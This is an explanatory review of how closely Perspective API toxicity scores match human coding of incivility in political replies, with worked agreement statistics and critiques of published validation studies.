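# How well automated toxicity scores match human judgements of incivility in political replies

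## Incivility, toxicity scores and the measures of agreement

Political replies are posts that answer or address a politician, a candidate or another person in a political discussion. Incivility in these replies is needless disrespect towards people, groups or the discussion itself. Because a politician's account can draw more replies than a research team could read, researchers, campaigns and platforms use automated classifiers. These give each text a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to judge it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, 50 of which use it to measure online discussion at scale. To test the scores, researchers compare them with human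 labels, which people assign by reading the same texts and sorting them by written rules.

A state senator who posts about a road bill might receive these two replies. One reads, "For heaven's sake, Senator, this is a damn stupid bill. Just fix the bloody potholes." The other reads, "Thank you for your service, Senator. May I respectfully suggest that citizens born abroad should lose the right to vote?" The pothole reply is rude but harms nobody, while the voting reply courteously asks the state to strip a group of people of a basic right. Human coders might call either or both uncivil, depending on the definition in their instructions. A toxicity classifier would probably give the pothole reply a high score and the voting reply a low one, whichever definition the coders used.

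### What counts as incivility

In *Online and Uncivil?*, Coe, Kenski and Rains (2014) studied comments on a newspaper's website and defined incivility as a needlessly disrespectful tone toward the forum, the people in it or the topic. Heated disagreement alone does not count as uncivil by this definition. Their coders looked for name-calling, aspersions, accusations of lying, vulgarity and disparaging remarks about the way someone talks. The pothole reply is uncivil on two counts because it swears and calls the bill stupid. The voting reply contains nothing on the list, so a coder who kept to the list would rate it civil.

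*Democracy online* (Papacharissi, 2004) had already separated politeness, meaning etiquette, from civility, meaning respect for the traditions of democracy. In its example, a driver who cuts someone off on the highway is rude but not necessarily uncivil. Papacharissi's coders marked a message as uncivil if the writer voiced a threat to democracy, assigned stereotypes or threatened other people's rights. They coded impoliteness separately, using a list that included name-calling, vulgarity, hyperbole, sarcasm and typing in capitals. This scheme reverses the labels on the two replies to the senator, making the pothole reply impolite but civil and the voting reply polite but uncivil.

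Papacharissi applied the scheme to 268 messages from ten political newsgroups on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion boards. The coders found 59 impolite messages (22%) and 38 uncivil ones (14.2%), with 80 messages impolite, uncivil or both. Those counts imply that only 17 messages were both, and that 21 of the 38 uncivil messages were polite in form. Her category of incivility is wider than bigotry, since most of the uncivil messages were classed that way for stereotyping an opponent, and the coding question gave "liberal" as an example of a mild stereotype. Eleven messages threatened someone's rights and six voiced a threat to democracy.

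Muddiman (2017), in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, uses "incivility" for two kinds of behaviour. Personal-level incivility covers insults, obscenity and displays such as yelling. Public-level incivility covers breaches of the political process, such as refusing to compromise, spreading misinformation and taking secret donations. In two experiments, people rated both kinds as uncivil and the personal kind as more uncivil. In the first, 258 Americans rated 24 one-sentence scenarios about political figures on a scale from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). Personal-level scenarios averaged 3.88, public-level ones 3.42 and civil ones 1.68. In the second, with 1,024 people, the averages were 3.64, 3.37 and 1.95.

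The two levels are not clearly separate. Muddiman wrote a scenario about phony campaign ads as a public-level breach, but it grouped with the insults when she analysed which ratings moved together. In the second experiment, a statistical model with one kind of incivility fitted the ratings almost as well as a model with two. The scenarios described only the conduct of politicians and, in the first experiment, media hosts, so the ranking may not hold for replies that members of the public write to them. The voting reply fits none of her coding categories well. The closest is ideological extremity, which her coders used for things like calling opponents Nazis.

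Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* (2022) treats incivility as a matter of tone, which people may use for emphasis in an otherwise reasonable argument, and intolerance as a matter of content that attacks or excludes people or groups and so denies them equal standing. A message can be uncivil, intolerant, both or neither. The pothole reply is uncivil but tolerant, and the voting reply is intolerant but civil in tone. The distinction is useful for measurement because rude form tends to show in the vocabulary, whereas a reader often has to understand what a sentence proposes to recognise its intolerance. One set of terms can accommodate all of these schemes: "impoliteness" for rude form, "intolerance" for the denial of equal standing, however politely put, and "incivility" for needless disrespect in general, though scholars set the limits of incivility differently.

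*Incivility Does Not Exist* takes the more radical position that no list of behaviours is adequate, because insults and ridicule, which campaign researchers usually code as uncivil, strike people differently in different situations. If so, a human label records how certain readers took a text in a certain setting, and no coder can identify incivility from the words alone. Muddiman's data support part of this. In her first experiment, participants rated identical conduct 2.90 on average when it came from figures in their own party and 3.35 when it came from figures in the other party. Party loyalty shifted the ratings, but every group of participants rated personal-level breaches worst, followed by public-level breaches and then civil conduct, so coders have something reasonably stable to agree on.

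### How Perspective produces a score

Perspective measures toxicity, a concept its maker defined for the tool. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition does not refer to rights or democracy. Hartmann and colleagues consider the link between toxic comments and people leaving empirically doubtful.

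To build the classifier, Jigsaw collects comments from places such as Wikipedia's discussion pages and the comment sections of *The New York Times*, and crowd workers judge them. According to notes from Jigsaw's documentation, reproduced by the software project ModsysML, three to ten raters see each comment and mark whether it is toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the same range for a data set that Jigsaw published, and adds that some comments went to thousands of raters. The wording of the question has varied. An archived Perspective API page, also titled *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy" instead of a yes or no. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the rating instructions also let raters apply the label for rudeness alone, or for the likely effect on readers alone, so the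 labels are looser than the published definition.

The share of raters who say "toxic" becomes the training target. If six raters out of ten mark a comment, its target is 0.6. A neural network then learns to predict that number from the text. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version that trained on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them English, drawn from comments that Perspective's own clients had sent in. It reads raw bytes instead of whole words, which makes it harder to fool with misspellings and emoji. The training uses cross-entropy, a penalty that, for a comment with target *y* and prediction *p*, equals

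$$-[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

The training loss is smallest when the prediction *p* equals the target *y*. For comments that the network cannot tell apart, the best prediction is their average target. A new comment's score is therefore a forecast, from the words alone, of the share of raters who would have called it toxic if they had rated it.

Perspective returns a separate score for each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Its website lists a seventh, sexually explicit content. Most researchers use only the toxicity score, but *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a study of tweets, averaged five of the attributes and called the result a tweet's overall toxicity. Unlike a single score, this average doesn't estimate the share of people who would describe the text in a particular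 way, so two papers that both report "toxicity" may be reporting different quantities.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Jigsaw's documentation interprets the score as the share of people who would consider a comment toxic, so 0.9 means nine in ten. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of how removing toxic tweets affects online discussion, likewise takes 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would call the text toxic. Even on this interpretation, a higher score does not mean a nastier text. Suppose nine raters in ten mark "You are an idiot, Senator" as toxic, but only six in ten mark a quiet remark about which school the senator's children attend, because the other four miss the threat. An accurate classifier would score the insult 0.9 and the threat 0.6, although the threat is more severe. Perspective also has a separate attribute for severe toxicity, which would be redundant if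 the ordinary score already tracked severity. A rise in the average toxicity score of replies from 0.20 to 0.25 therefore does not show that the replies became harsher.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score does not correspond to severity, prevalence or agreement among raters, because Jigsaw normalises scores against a data set in which half the texts are toxic. By contrast, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic output from language models, treated scores from an earlier version as probabilities, because that version's developers had calibrated it by adjusting the outputs until they matched observed frequencies.

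Much of this dispute depends on which sample the frequencies come from. In a sample where half the texts are toxic, a score of 0.8 is exactly right if there are four toxic texts with that score for every harmless one. If the same classifier is applied to replies of which one in five is toxic, harmless texts are four times as common relative to toxic ones as before. The ratio of toxic to harmless texts at 0.8 becomes four to four, so only half of the replies with that score are toxic. If one reply in twenty is toxic, the ratio is four to nineteen, and about 17% of the replies with that score are toxic.

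Human ratings fit this picture fairly well. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) sorted comments into bands by their Perspective score and had people rate them. People judged a larger share of comments toxic in each higher band, but even in the top band they judged about as many harmless as toxic. The result shows that scores can put comments in roughly the right order and still be too high. It does not prove that the mix of texts is the cause, because the participants may have been more tolerant than Jigsaw's raters.

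To count toxic texts, researchers usually set a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. The documentation that ModsysML reproduces recommends that social scientists who study harassment experiment with 0.7 or 0.9. It suggests 0.9 or 0.95 for engineers who filter training data, because low thresholds make bias more likely. *RealToxicityPrompts* used 0.5. No threshold is correct in itself, so researchers have to justify their choice against human labels from their own material.

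Researchers can run that check on Perspective only until 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets as the last day of service. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and a shift in its mission to new challenges. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets so that later researchers can still compare Perspective with new instruments, whether open classifiers or large language models that label texts on request.

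### The measures, on 1,000 invented replies

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 replies to legislators. A trained coder labels each one uncivil or civil, and the researcher flags every reply with a toxicity score of 0.7 or more.

| | Coder: uncivil | Coder: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (0.7 or more) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged (below 0.7) | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

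The base rate is the share of replies that the coder calls uncivil, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The classifier and the coder agree on 860 replies (80 uncivil and 780 civil), so accuracy is 86%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 80%, because when most replies are civil, accuracy depends mainly on leaving civil replies unflagged.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are uncivil, and a classifier flags 100 replies, 80 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are uncivil, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Recall is the share of uncivil replies that the classifier flags, here 80 of 200, or 0.40. The classifier is usually right when it flags a reply, but it misses more than half of the uncivil ones. A researcher who counted flags would therefore report that 10% of replies were uncivil, when the true figure is 20%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice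 their product divided by their sum, and it stays close to the lower of the two. Here it is 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20, or 0.53.

These measures fall when a classifier and the human coders use different definitions, just as they do when the classifier makes mistakes. In Papacharissi's newsgroup counts, 59 messages were impolite, 38 were uncivil and 17 were both. A classifier that flagged exactly the 59 impolite messages would detect impoliteness perfectly, but checked against her incivility labels it would score a precision of 0.29 (17 of 59), a recall of 0.45 (17 of 38) and an F1 of 0.35. Anyone who saw only the F1 would conclude that the classifier was poor, although every disagreement came from the difference between impoliteness and incivility.

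Lowering the threshold trades precision for recall. If the researcher lowers it to 0.5 and the classifier now flags 240 replies, 120 of them uncivil, precision falls to 0.50 and recall rises to 0.60. F1 barely changes, to 0.55, although false alarms rise from 20 to 120.

The base rate of incivility matters just as much. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier in the table catches 40% of uncivil replies and wrongly flags 2.5% of civil ones. If it did the same on 1,000 replies of which only 50 were uncivil, it would flag 20 uncivil replies and about 24 civil ones. Recall would still be 0.40, but precision would drop from 0.80 to 0.45 and F1 from 0.53 to 0.43. Some studies oversample hostile replies so that coders have enough to work with. The precision these studies report will be too high for an ordinary stream of replies.

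Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges after allowing for chance. In the table the coder calls 20% of replies uncivil and the classifier flags 10%. If each had handed out labels at random at those rates, both would have said "uncivil" for 2% of replies (0.20 × 0.10) and "civil" for 72% (0.80 × 0.90), so they would have agreed 74% of the time by luck. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they actually covered:

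$$\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.74}{1-0.74}=0.46$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, despite its 80% accuracy.

Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but is calculated from disagreement and pools everyone's labels. The table holds 2,000 labels, one from the coder and one from the classifier for each reply, and 300 of them are "uncivil". Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 25.5% of the time. The coder and classifier differ on 14% of replies, so alpha is 1 − 0.14/0.255, or 0.45. With two judges and many texts, alpha is usually close to kappa, and researchers often prefer it because it also handles more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales. For comparison, the two people who coded news texts for Muddiman reached an alpha of 0.77 for personal-level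 incivility and 0.78 for public-level incivility.

Measures of agreement correct for chance using different assumptions, which can change the score substantially. Papacharissi reported a reliability of 0.91 for incivility, using an index by Perreault and Leigh that sets chance agreement at one half when there are two categories. That score implies that her coders agreed on about 91% of messages. But if each coder called 14.2% of messages uncivil, they would have agreed on about 76% by chance, and kappa would have been roughly 0.65. Both figures describe the same coding, so comparing the 0.91 directly with another study's kappa would be misleading.

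Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the yes-or-no labels in the table, it is 0.50. More often, researchers correlate the raw scores with a finer human measure, such as the share of coders who called each reply uncivil, which avoids the need to choose a threshold. But correlation does not detect errors of scale. If a classifier always returned half of the coders' share, the correlation would be 1, yet no reply could score above 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7 would flag nothing.

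*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports that Perspective's scores correlate at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. These figures compare programs with one another, not with human judgements. Detoxify learned from data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, so it may well make the same errors as Perspective. If both programs missed the incivility in the voting reply, their scores for it would still agree.

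Developers commonly report the area under the curve (AUC) when they describe their own tools. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *RealToxicityPrompts* gives an AUC of 0.97 for the version of Perspective it used. AUC depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models on the same test set. It also means that researchers cannot use AUC to work out how many of the replies flagged at a threshold of 0.7 a coder would also call uncivil.

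## The view that a toxicity score is a good enough measure of incivility

Researchers who count hostile posts with Perspective generally accept that it can misjudge a single reply. They argue that toxicity and incivility are nearly the same idea, that the score agrees with human judgements about as well as people agree with each other, and that a study of millions of posts needs only averages and trends. Several research teams also paid people to check the scores on their own data. The results are respectable, but they support a narrower claim than the researchers sometimes make.

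### The case for the score

Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied how newcomers adapt to the tone of political forums on Reddit. They judged incivility to be the closest to toxicity of the various terms researchers use for bad behaviour. They noted that most definitions of incivility centre on rudeness in politics, though Papacharissi's does not.

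Kim, Guess and colleagues went further in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, a study of comments on news organisations' Facebook pages, and used "toxicity" and "incivility" interchangeably. They counted a comment as uncivil if it showed disrespect through insults, profanity, name-calling, personal attacks, or racist, sexist or xenophobic terms. They warned that their findings may not hold for intolerance or antidemocratic attitudes expressed politely. Under this definition, a high score for the reply about the bloody potholes is correct, and so is a low score for the courteous reply that proposed taking the vote from citizens born abroad. The voting reply may do more harm to democracy, but it falls outside what the study set out to measure.

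*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) defines incivility as impolite language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful. This definition fits Perspective even more closely, because a toxicity score predicts how many raters would object to a text and so comes close to estimating incivility directly.

Jigsaw trained its first Perspective model on 100,000 Wikipedia comments with ten annotations each, and reported that it was as accurate as three annotators combined. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, cite a more modest result from their own earlier evaluation on comments from political communities, where Perspective's classification was on average comparable to a single human judgement. Content analysts commonly let one trained coder label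 most of their texts, so a team that accepts this practice has no obvious reason to reject a program that does equally well.

Scale makes the program attractive. Frimer and colleagues had 1.3 million tweets and considered human judges infeasible. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would need about 3,600 hours. A study of that size also doesn't need a correct verdict on every text. In their 2021 paper, Rajadesingan and colleagues followed what statisticians call the quantification approach: if the aim is to estimate how common something is, it can be better to spend human labels on correcting a crude classifier than on improving it. They wanted to know how much of Reddit's discussion was political. They sorted comments into ten bands by a classifier's output, had people label a sample from each band, and estimated the political share of a subreddit as

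$$p=\sum_{k=1}^{10} W_k\,p_k$$

where $W_k$ is the share of the subreddit's comments that fall in band $k$ and $p_k$ is the share of that band that people called political. The classifier can be wrong about many individual comments and the total can still be right, provided the human samples represent the comments in each band.

Some comparisons work even if toxicity scores are consistently too high or too low. Rajadesingan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective as the same measure across subreddits, without expecting them to share its notion of toxicity. They compared what the same people wrote in one forum with what they had written elsewhere the month before. If Perspective overrates swearing by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels out when the scores are compared.

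### Sixteen million tweets to Congress

Theocharis, Barberá and colleagues (2020), in *The Dynamics of Political Incivility on Twitter*, applied this reasoning to messages that politicians receive. They collected 16,002,098 tweets that mentioned a member of the US Congress between October 2016 and December 2017. Of these, 11,222,146 were direct replies, and the rest mentioned a member without replying to one of the member's tweets. Most of the analyses, including the headline figures, combine the two groups.

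Crowd workers labelled a random sample of 4,000 tweets as civil or uncivil. The instructions defined "uncivil" to include name-calling, accusations of lying, vulgarity, sarcasm and typing in capitals, as well as stereotypes and threats to people's rights, so the label combined what Papacharissi had coded separately as impoliteness and incivility. The workers had to give the answer they thought most people would give, rather than their own opinion, which brings the labels closer to what Perspective predicts. Average agreement between workers was 89%, and they labelled 26% of the tweets uncivil.

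The team's first classifiers, trained on these labels alone, performed poorly. To get more training data, the researchers ran the 4,000 tweets and 16,000 others through Perspective. They fitted a model that predicted the human labels from Perspective's scores, with an accuracy of 83% and an AUC of 0.80, and used it to label the other 16,000. Then they trained the final classifier, a regression that predicts incivility from the words in a tweet and ignores words that add little to the prediction. This classifier, rather than Perspective, scored the full 16 million tweets, but four-fifths of its training labels were based on Perspective's scores.

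On held-out tweets, the final classifier had an accuracy of 90%. Its precision was 73% and its recall 61% for uncivil tweets (an F1 of about 0.66), compared with 92% and 95% for civil tweets. Theocharis and colleagues concluded that their method "approximates the quality of human coding", since its accuracy was about the same as the coders' 89%.

That conclusion depends on whose labels the held-out tweets carried. The researchers describe the test set as a random 20% of "our data set", which could mean the 4,000 hand-labelled tweets or all 20,000. A note to the paper defines recall by reference to human annotators, which points to the hand-labelled tweets. The arithmetic points the other way. Given a precision of 73% and a recall of 61%, the remaining figures depend only on how many tweets in the test set were uncivil:

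| | Reported | If 17% were uncivil | If 26% were uncivil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Precision, civil tweets | 92% | 92% | 87% |
| Recall, civil tweets | 95% | 95% | 92% |

The test set seems to have been about 17% or 18% uncivil, which fits a fifth of all 20,000 tweets much better than a fifth of the hand-labelled ones. A fifth of the hand-labelled tweets would be 800 tweets from a pool that was 26% uncivil, and a random draw of that size would have to land more than five standard errors below its expected value to be only 18% uncivil. A fifth of all the tweets would include about 800 hand-labelled tweets, 26% of them uncivil, and about 3,200 machine-labelled ones, of which the model would have called roughly 15% uncivil. That rate is plausible, because a model that picks the more likely label when it is unsure tends to flag fewer tweets than people do.

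If this reading is right, the 90% figure mostly measures agreement with a model built on Perspective's scores, and accuracy against human labels is probably lower. If the final classifier had the same 83% accuracy against human labels as the model it was trained from, it would need only about 92% on the machine-labelled tweets to reach 90% overall. For comparison, labelling every tweet civil would give 74% accuracy on the hand-labelled tweets.

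Even taken at face value, the comparison with the coders makes the classifier look better than it is, because neither figure corrects for chance agreement. Two coders who each call 26% of tweets uncivil would agree about 62% of the time by chance, so 89% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.71. The classifier's reported figures give a kappa of about 0.6, which is decent but somewhat lower than the coders' agreement with one another.

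Theocharis and colleagues' main result was that about 18% of the tweets were uncivil, with daily figures between 15% and 20%. They acknowledged that the classifier's low recall might make this an underestimate. The 4,000 hand-labelled tweets were a random sample of the whole collection, so the 26% that coders marked as uncivil is also an estimate of the overall rate, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The classifier's figure is almost a third lower. The 4,000 human labels were therefore a better guide to the level of incivility than the 16 million machine labels.

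The classifier can track incivility from day to day, while 4,000 labels spread over fourteen months are too few to do so. The daily rate rose before the 2016 election, during the fights over repealing the Affordable Care Act in March and May 2017, and after the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville that August. Of all the topics legislators tweeted about, Charlottesville also drew the most uncivil replies. Hostility would be expected at these times, so the pattern is some evidence that the classifier tracks real changes in it.

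Comparisons between groups are less reliable, because averaging removes errors only when they affect both groups equally. The study found no clear difference between the incivility that women and men in Congress received, but the classifier caught 62% of the uncivil tweets addressed to men and only 54% of those addressed to women. Theocharis and colleagues say this gap may partly explain why they found no clear difference. They suggest it may have arisen because their training sample held more tweets to men or because people insult women in different words.

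### Checks by other teams

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) includes one of the more careful direct checks of Perspective. It covers 1.18 million conversations (58.5 million tweets) that began with a tweet by or mentioning one of five news outlets or 1,430 candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. Three crowd workers labelled each of 3,000 randomly drawn tweets as toxic or not, and the majority label was used. The researchers used 600 of these tweets to choose a threshold that balanced precision and recall (0.531) and the other 2,400 to test it. Accuracy was 0.82, AUC 0.86 and F1 0.63. On the tweets where all three workers agreed, these rose to 0.91, 0.95 and 0.73.

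Supporters of this view can fairly read the higher figures as a sign that Perspective does well when human judgements are clear, and that much of its apparent error comes from texts on which people disagree. Disagreement was common. Krippendorff's alpha among the workers was 0.32, far below the 0.77 and 0.78 that Muddiman's two coders reached on news texts. This weakens the claim that Perspective is as good as a single rater, because matching one rater is a low bar when raters agree so little. A panel also has an advantage over a program, because its raters make somewhat different mistakes and a vote removes some of them, while a classifier repeats the same mistake on the same kind of sentence.

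The check has two limits as evidence about political replies. All 3,000 labelled tweets came from the news conversations, although the study also reports results for the conversations around candidates. The workers applied Perspective's own definition of toxicity, so the check tests whether the score predicts how people apply that definition. It leaves open whether a coder using a definition of incivility would agree with the score.

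Saveski and colleagues guarded against some of the errors they had found. They report that thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 gave the same patterns. They also tested whether users who post toxic tweets tend to follow one another, then repeated the analysis counting a user as toxic only after four toxic tweets, so that a few misclassified tweets could not put someone in the wrong group. On a scale where 0 means no tendency and 1 means that users follow only others in their own group, the result rose from 0.15 to 0.23 in the news conversations and from 0.125 to 0.20 in the midterm ones. Random misclassification usually weakens such a pattern, so a stronger result under the stricter rule is reassuring. Theocharis and colleagues reported that up to 38% of users had sent at least one uncivil tweet. That figure is more fragile, because a single false positive is enough to add a user to the total.

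Kim and colleagues checked the Perspective score by having people compare comments instead of labelling them. They took 1,000 real Facebook comments and 1,000 that survey respondents had written about the same news stories, and paired each comment with 20 others, making 20,000 pairs. Crowd workers picked the more uncivil comment in each pair. The share of comparisons in which a comment was judged more uncivil correlated with its Perspective score at 0.79, both for the Facebook comments and for the survey comments. This method suits the purpose well because people often find it easier to say which of two comments is ruder than to decide whether a single comment counts as rude.

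The correlation may still be somewhat too high. The researchers drew 100 comments from each of ten groups arranged by Perspective score. If each group covered an equal range of scores, very toxic comments were much more common in the test than on Facebook, and that wider spread of scores would raise the correlation. The researchers also told workers that more severe name-calling or profanity generally makes a comment more uncivil, and Perspective is good at detecting both.

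In their other check, Kim and colleagues compiled 295 word stems that were either profane or clearly name-calling, and searched for them in all 6.5 million Facebook comments. The proportion of comments containing such a word rose almost perfectly in step with the toxicity score, but for individual comments the correlation between the score and the presence of a listed word was only 0.65. The score is therefore much more reliable for comparing how common these words are in large groups of comments than for judging whether a particular comment contains one. This check can't confirm that the score captures incivility that uses none of the listed words.

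Much of the study's use of the scores relies on this strength. Facebook comments averaged 0.330 and the survey respondents' comments 0.186, a large gap, and the correlation with human ratings was the same in both groups. In an experiment, the researchers randomly chose which respondents saw popular Facebook comments before writing their own. The most toxic examples raised the toxicity score of what people wrote from 0.21 to 0.33. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group wrote in a style that Perspective misjudges, unless the examples changed how people wrote.

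Frimer and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of tweets by members of Congress, which tend to be more polished than the replies to them. The correlation was 0.63 (0.65 for Democratic observers and 0.58 for Republican ones), so the scores account for about 40% of the variation in the ratings. Frimer and colleagues report that incivility rose by 23% over a decade, which is a move from 11.8 to 14.5 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 100. Their printed examples of highly uncivil tweets and speeches score between 45 and 49, so on their own interpretation of the score, slightly fewer than half of observers would find each one rude. The rise in incivility also appeared in measures of hate speech, uncivil words and swearing, so it does not depend on Perspective alone.

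This trend does not carry over to replies. Frimer and colleagues describe Theocharis's work as a study of incivility among political elites that found no overall trend, but it measured incivility in what members of the public wrote to politicians. Both results can be true because they concern different writers.

Comparing toxicity scores between settings needs more care than comparing them within one, as the 2021 Reddit study by Rajadesingan and colleagues shows. Among comments that their political classifier scored between 0.5 and 0.6, people judged 47.5% of those in political subreddits to be political, and 18.9% of those in other subreddits. The researchers corrected for this difference, but did not correct the toxicity scores in the same way. They averaged Perspective's raw output and concluded that replies between members of opposing parties were toxic 29.8% of the time in political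 subreddits and 24.4% in non-political ones. This 5.4-point gap may well be real, but part of it could come from the tool if Perspective's scores shift between communities as the political classifier's did.

### Agreement between classifiers

Another argument for the score is that separately built tools rank texts in much the same order. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* compared three tools on 5 million political tweets by a representative sample of American users, and found that Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. The study's main finding, that deleting toxic tweets changes the mix of subjects people discuss, held with all three tools, so it is hard to attribute to the quirks of any one of them.

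The 0.85 correlation between the tools is stronger evidence of their accuracy if their errors are independent. In that case, it equals the product of each tool's correlation with true toxicity, so two equally good tools would each correlate with true toxicity at about 0.92. Checks against human ratings, on other texts, gave 0.79 and 0.63. Noise in the human ratings could explain part of the difference. Shared errors could explain the rest, and they are likely with Detoxify because it was trained on Jigsaw's data.

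The correlation with OpenAI's tool is better evidence because the tool comes from a different company, but it is also weaker. That tool gives no toxicity score, so the researchers used its highest category score, which is harder to compare with a toxicity score. Correlations also do not show whether one tool gives higher scores than another on average. The average tweet scored 0.19 on Perspective, 0.11 on Detoxify and 0.12 on OpenAI's tool, so a researcher would report average toxicity more than 50% higher using Perspective than using either of the others.

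### Replies in the 2024 election

Researchers still use the score in this way. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, scored the toxicity of 261,501 political posts on X (formerly Twitter) and 2,415,781 direct replies to them, all from the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to classify the posts and the people who replied as Democratic, Republican or unsure. To check these party labels, two people labelled 384 posts and 384 replies. The model's F1, averaged over the three categories, was 0.73 for posts and 0.81 for replies. The study uses Perspective's toxicity scores as given, without a similar check.

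Replies to Democratic posts had a higher median toxicity score than replies to Republican posts (0.199 against 0.178). In a sample this large almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. Singh and colleagues measure it with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random text from one group outscores a random text from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.038, which means that a random reply to a Democratic post would outscore a random reply to a Republican post about 52% of the time. Singh and colleagues call the overall effects negligible. The difference was larger between replies across party lines and replies within a party. On Republican posts, the median was 0.263 for Democrats' replies and 0.164 for Republicans', and on Democratic posts it was 0.237 for Republicans' replies and 0.156 for Democrats'.

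The paper lists several limits. Most of Perspective's training comments came from Wikipedia and news sites, so it may miss some of the slang, irony and veiled insults that people use on X. The collection includes only posts and replies with political keywords, so it misses a reply that consists only of "idiot". The results come from one platform and one election, and some of the party labels are wrong. The language problem matters most for the smallest results. If Perspective were slightly better at recognising one party's slang than the other's, that alone could produce a gap of 0.02 between replies to the two parties' posts. Only a much larger bias could produce the gaps of 0.08 and 0.10 between cross-party and same-party replies, particularly as Republicans' replies score higher in one case and Democrats' in the other.

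## The view that toxicity scores measure something else

The human checks by Saveski and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues show how well the score predicts what people find rude. Critics can accept that it does this fairly well and still object when researchers report the result as political incivility. If incivility differs from toxicity, a team can use an accurate classifier, a sensible threshold and millions of posts and still measure the wrong quantity.

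### Why no threshold closes the gap

A toxicity score ranks texts in a single order, and a threshold splits that order at one point. Perspective would probably score the reply about the bloody potholes well above the courteous reply that proposed taking the vote from citizens born abroad. If so, no threshold can match a coder who follows Papacharissi and labels only the voting reply uncivil, because any threshold low enough to flag that reply also flags the pothole reply. Collecting more replies doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of rudeness more precise.

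Oh and Downey (2025), in *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse*, add a political objection, using Perspective as their example. They write from a radical democratic standpoint, which treats open conflict as a normal part of democracy, and they separate incivility from intolerance because the two have different implications for democratic discussion. A moderator who relied on a measure of rude wording would remove the angry citizen's reply about the potholes and leave up the proposal to strip people of the vote.

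This argument holds only if incivility is defined as more than rude wording, so the critics also need evidence that what political scientists code as incivility differs enough from toxicity to matter.

### Tweets by members of Congress

*Incivility or Invalidity?* (Gervais, Dye and Chin, *American Politics Research*, 2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report its main result, that the highest F1 across all possible thresholds was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, coders would have considered about two in three flagged tweets civil, and about two in three uncivil tweets would have gone unflagged.

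Testing every cut-off rules out the common defence that a study got poor results because it picked the wrong one. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), a study of posts by US legislators, notes that people commonly associate political incivility with rudeness, quotes Perspective's definition and concludes that "it would be reasonable to assume" the classifier can identify the markers of political incivility. The study then used hand-annotated posts to choose a cut-off of 0.82. Such annotation can find the best cut-off, but it cannot change how the classifier ranks the posts. On the tweets that Gervais and colleagues coded, even the best cut-off performed poorly.

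The figure of 0.33 also says something about how rare incivility was in their sample. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*. The F1 at that threshold is

$$F_1=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

and the best F1 at any threshold cannot be lower than this. A maximum of 0.33 therefore means that the coders called at most about 20% of the tweets uncivil. The true share may have been much smaller, and F1 tends to fall as the base rate falls, so some of the distance between 0.33 and the 0.63 that Saveski and colleagues reported could come from scarcity.

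Researchers also cannot tell from the F1 why the scores and the coders disagreed. A perfect detector of impoliteness would have had an F1 of 0.35 against Papacharissi's incivility labels, so a difference in concept alone could produce an F1 this low, but so could a classifier that measured the right concept badly. To distinguish these two causes, researchers would need the same coders to label the same tweets twice, once for incivility and once for toxicity.

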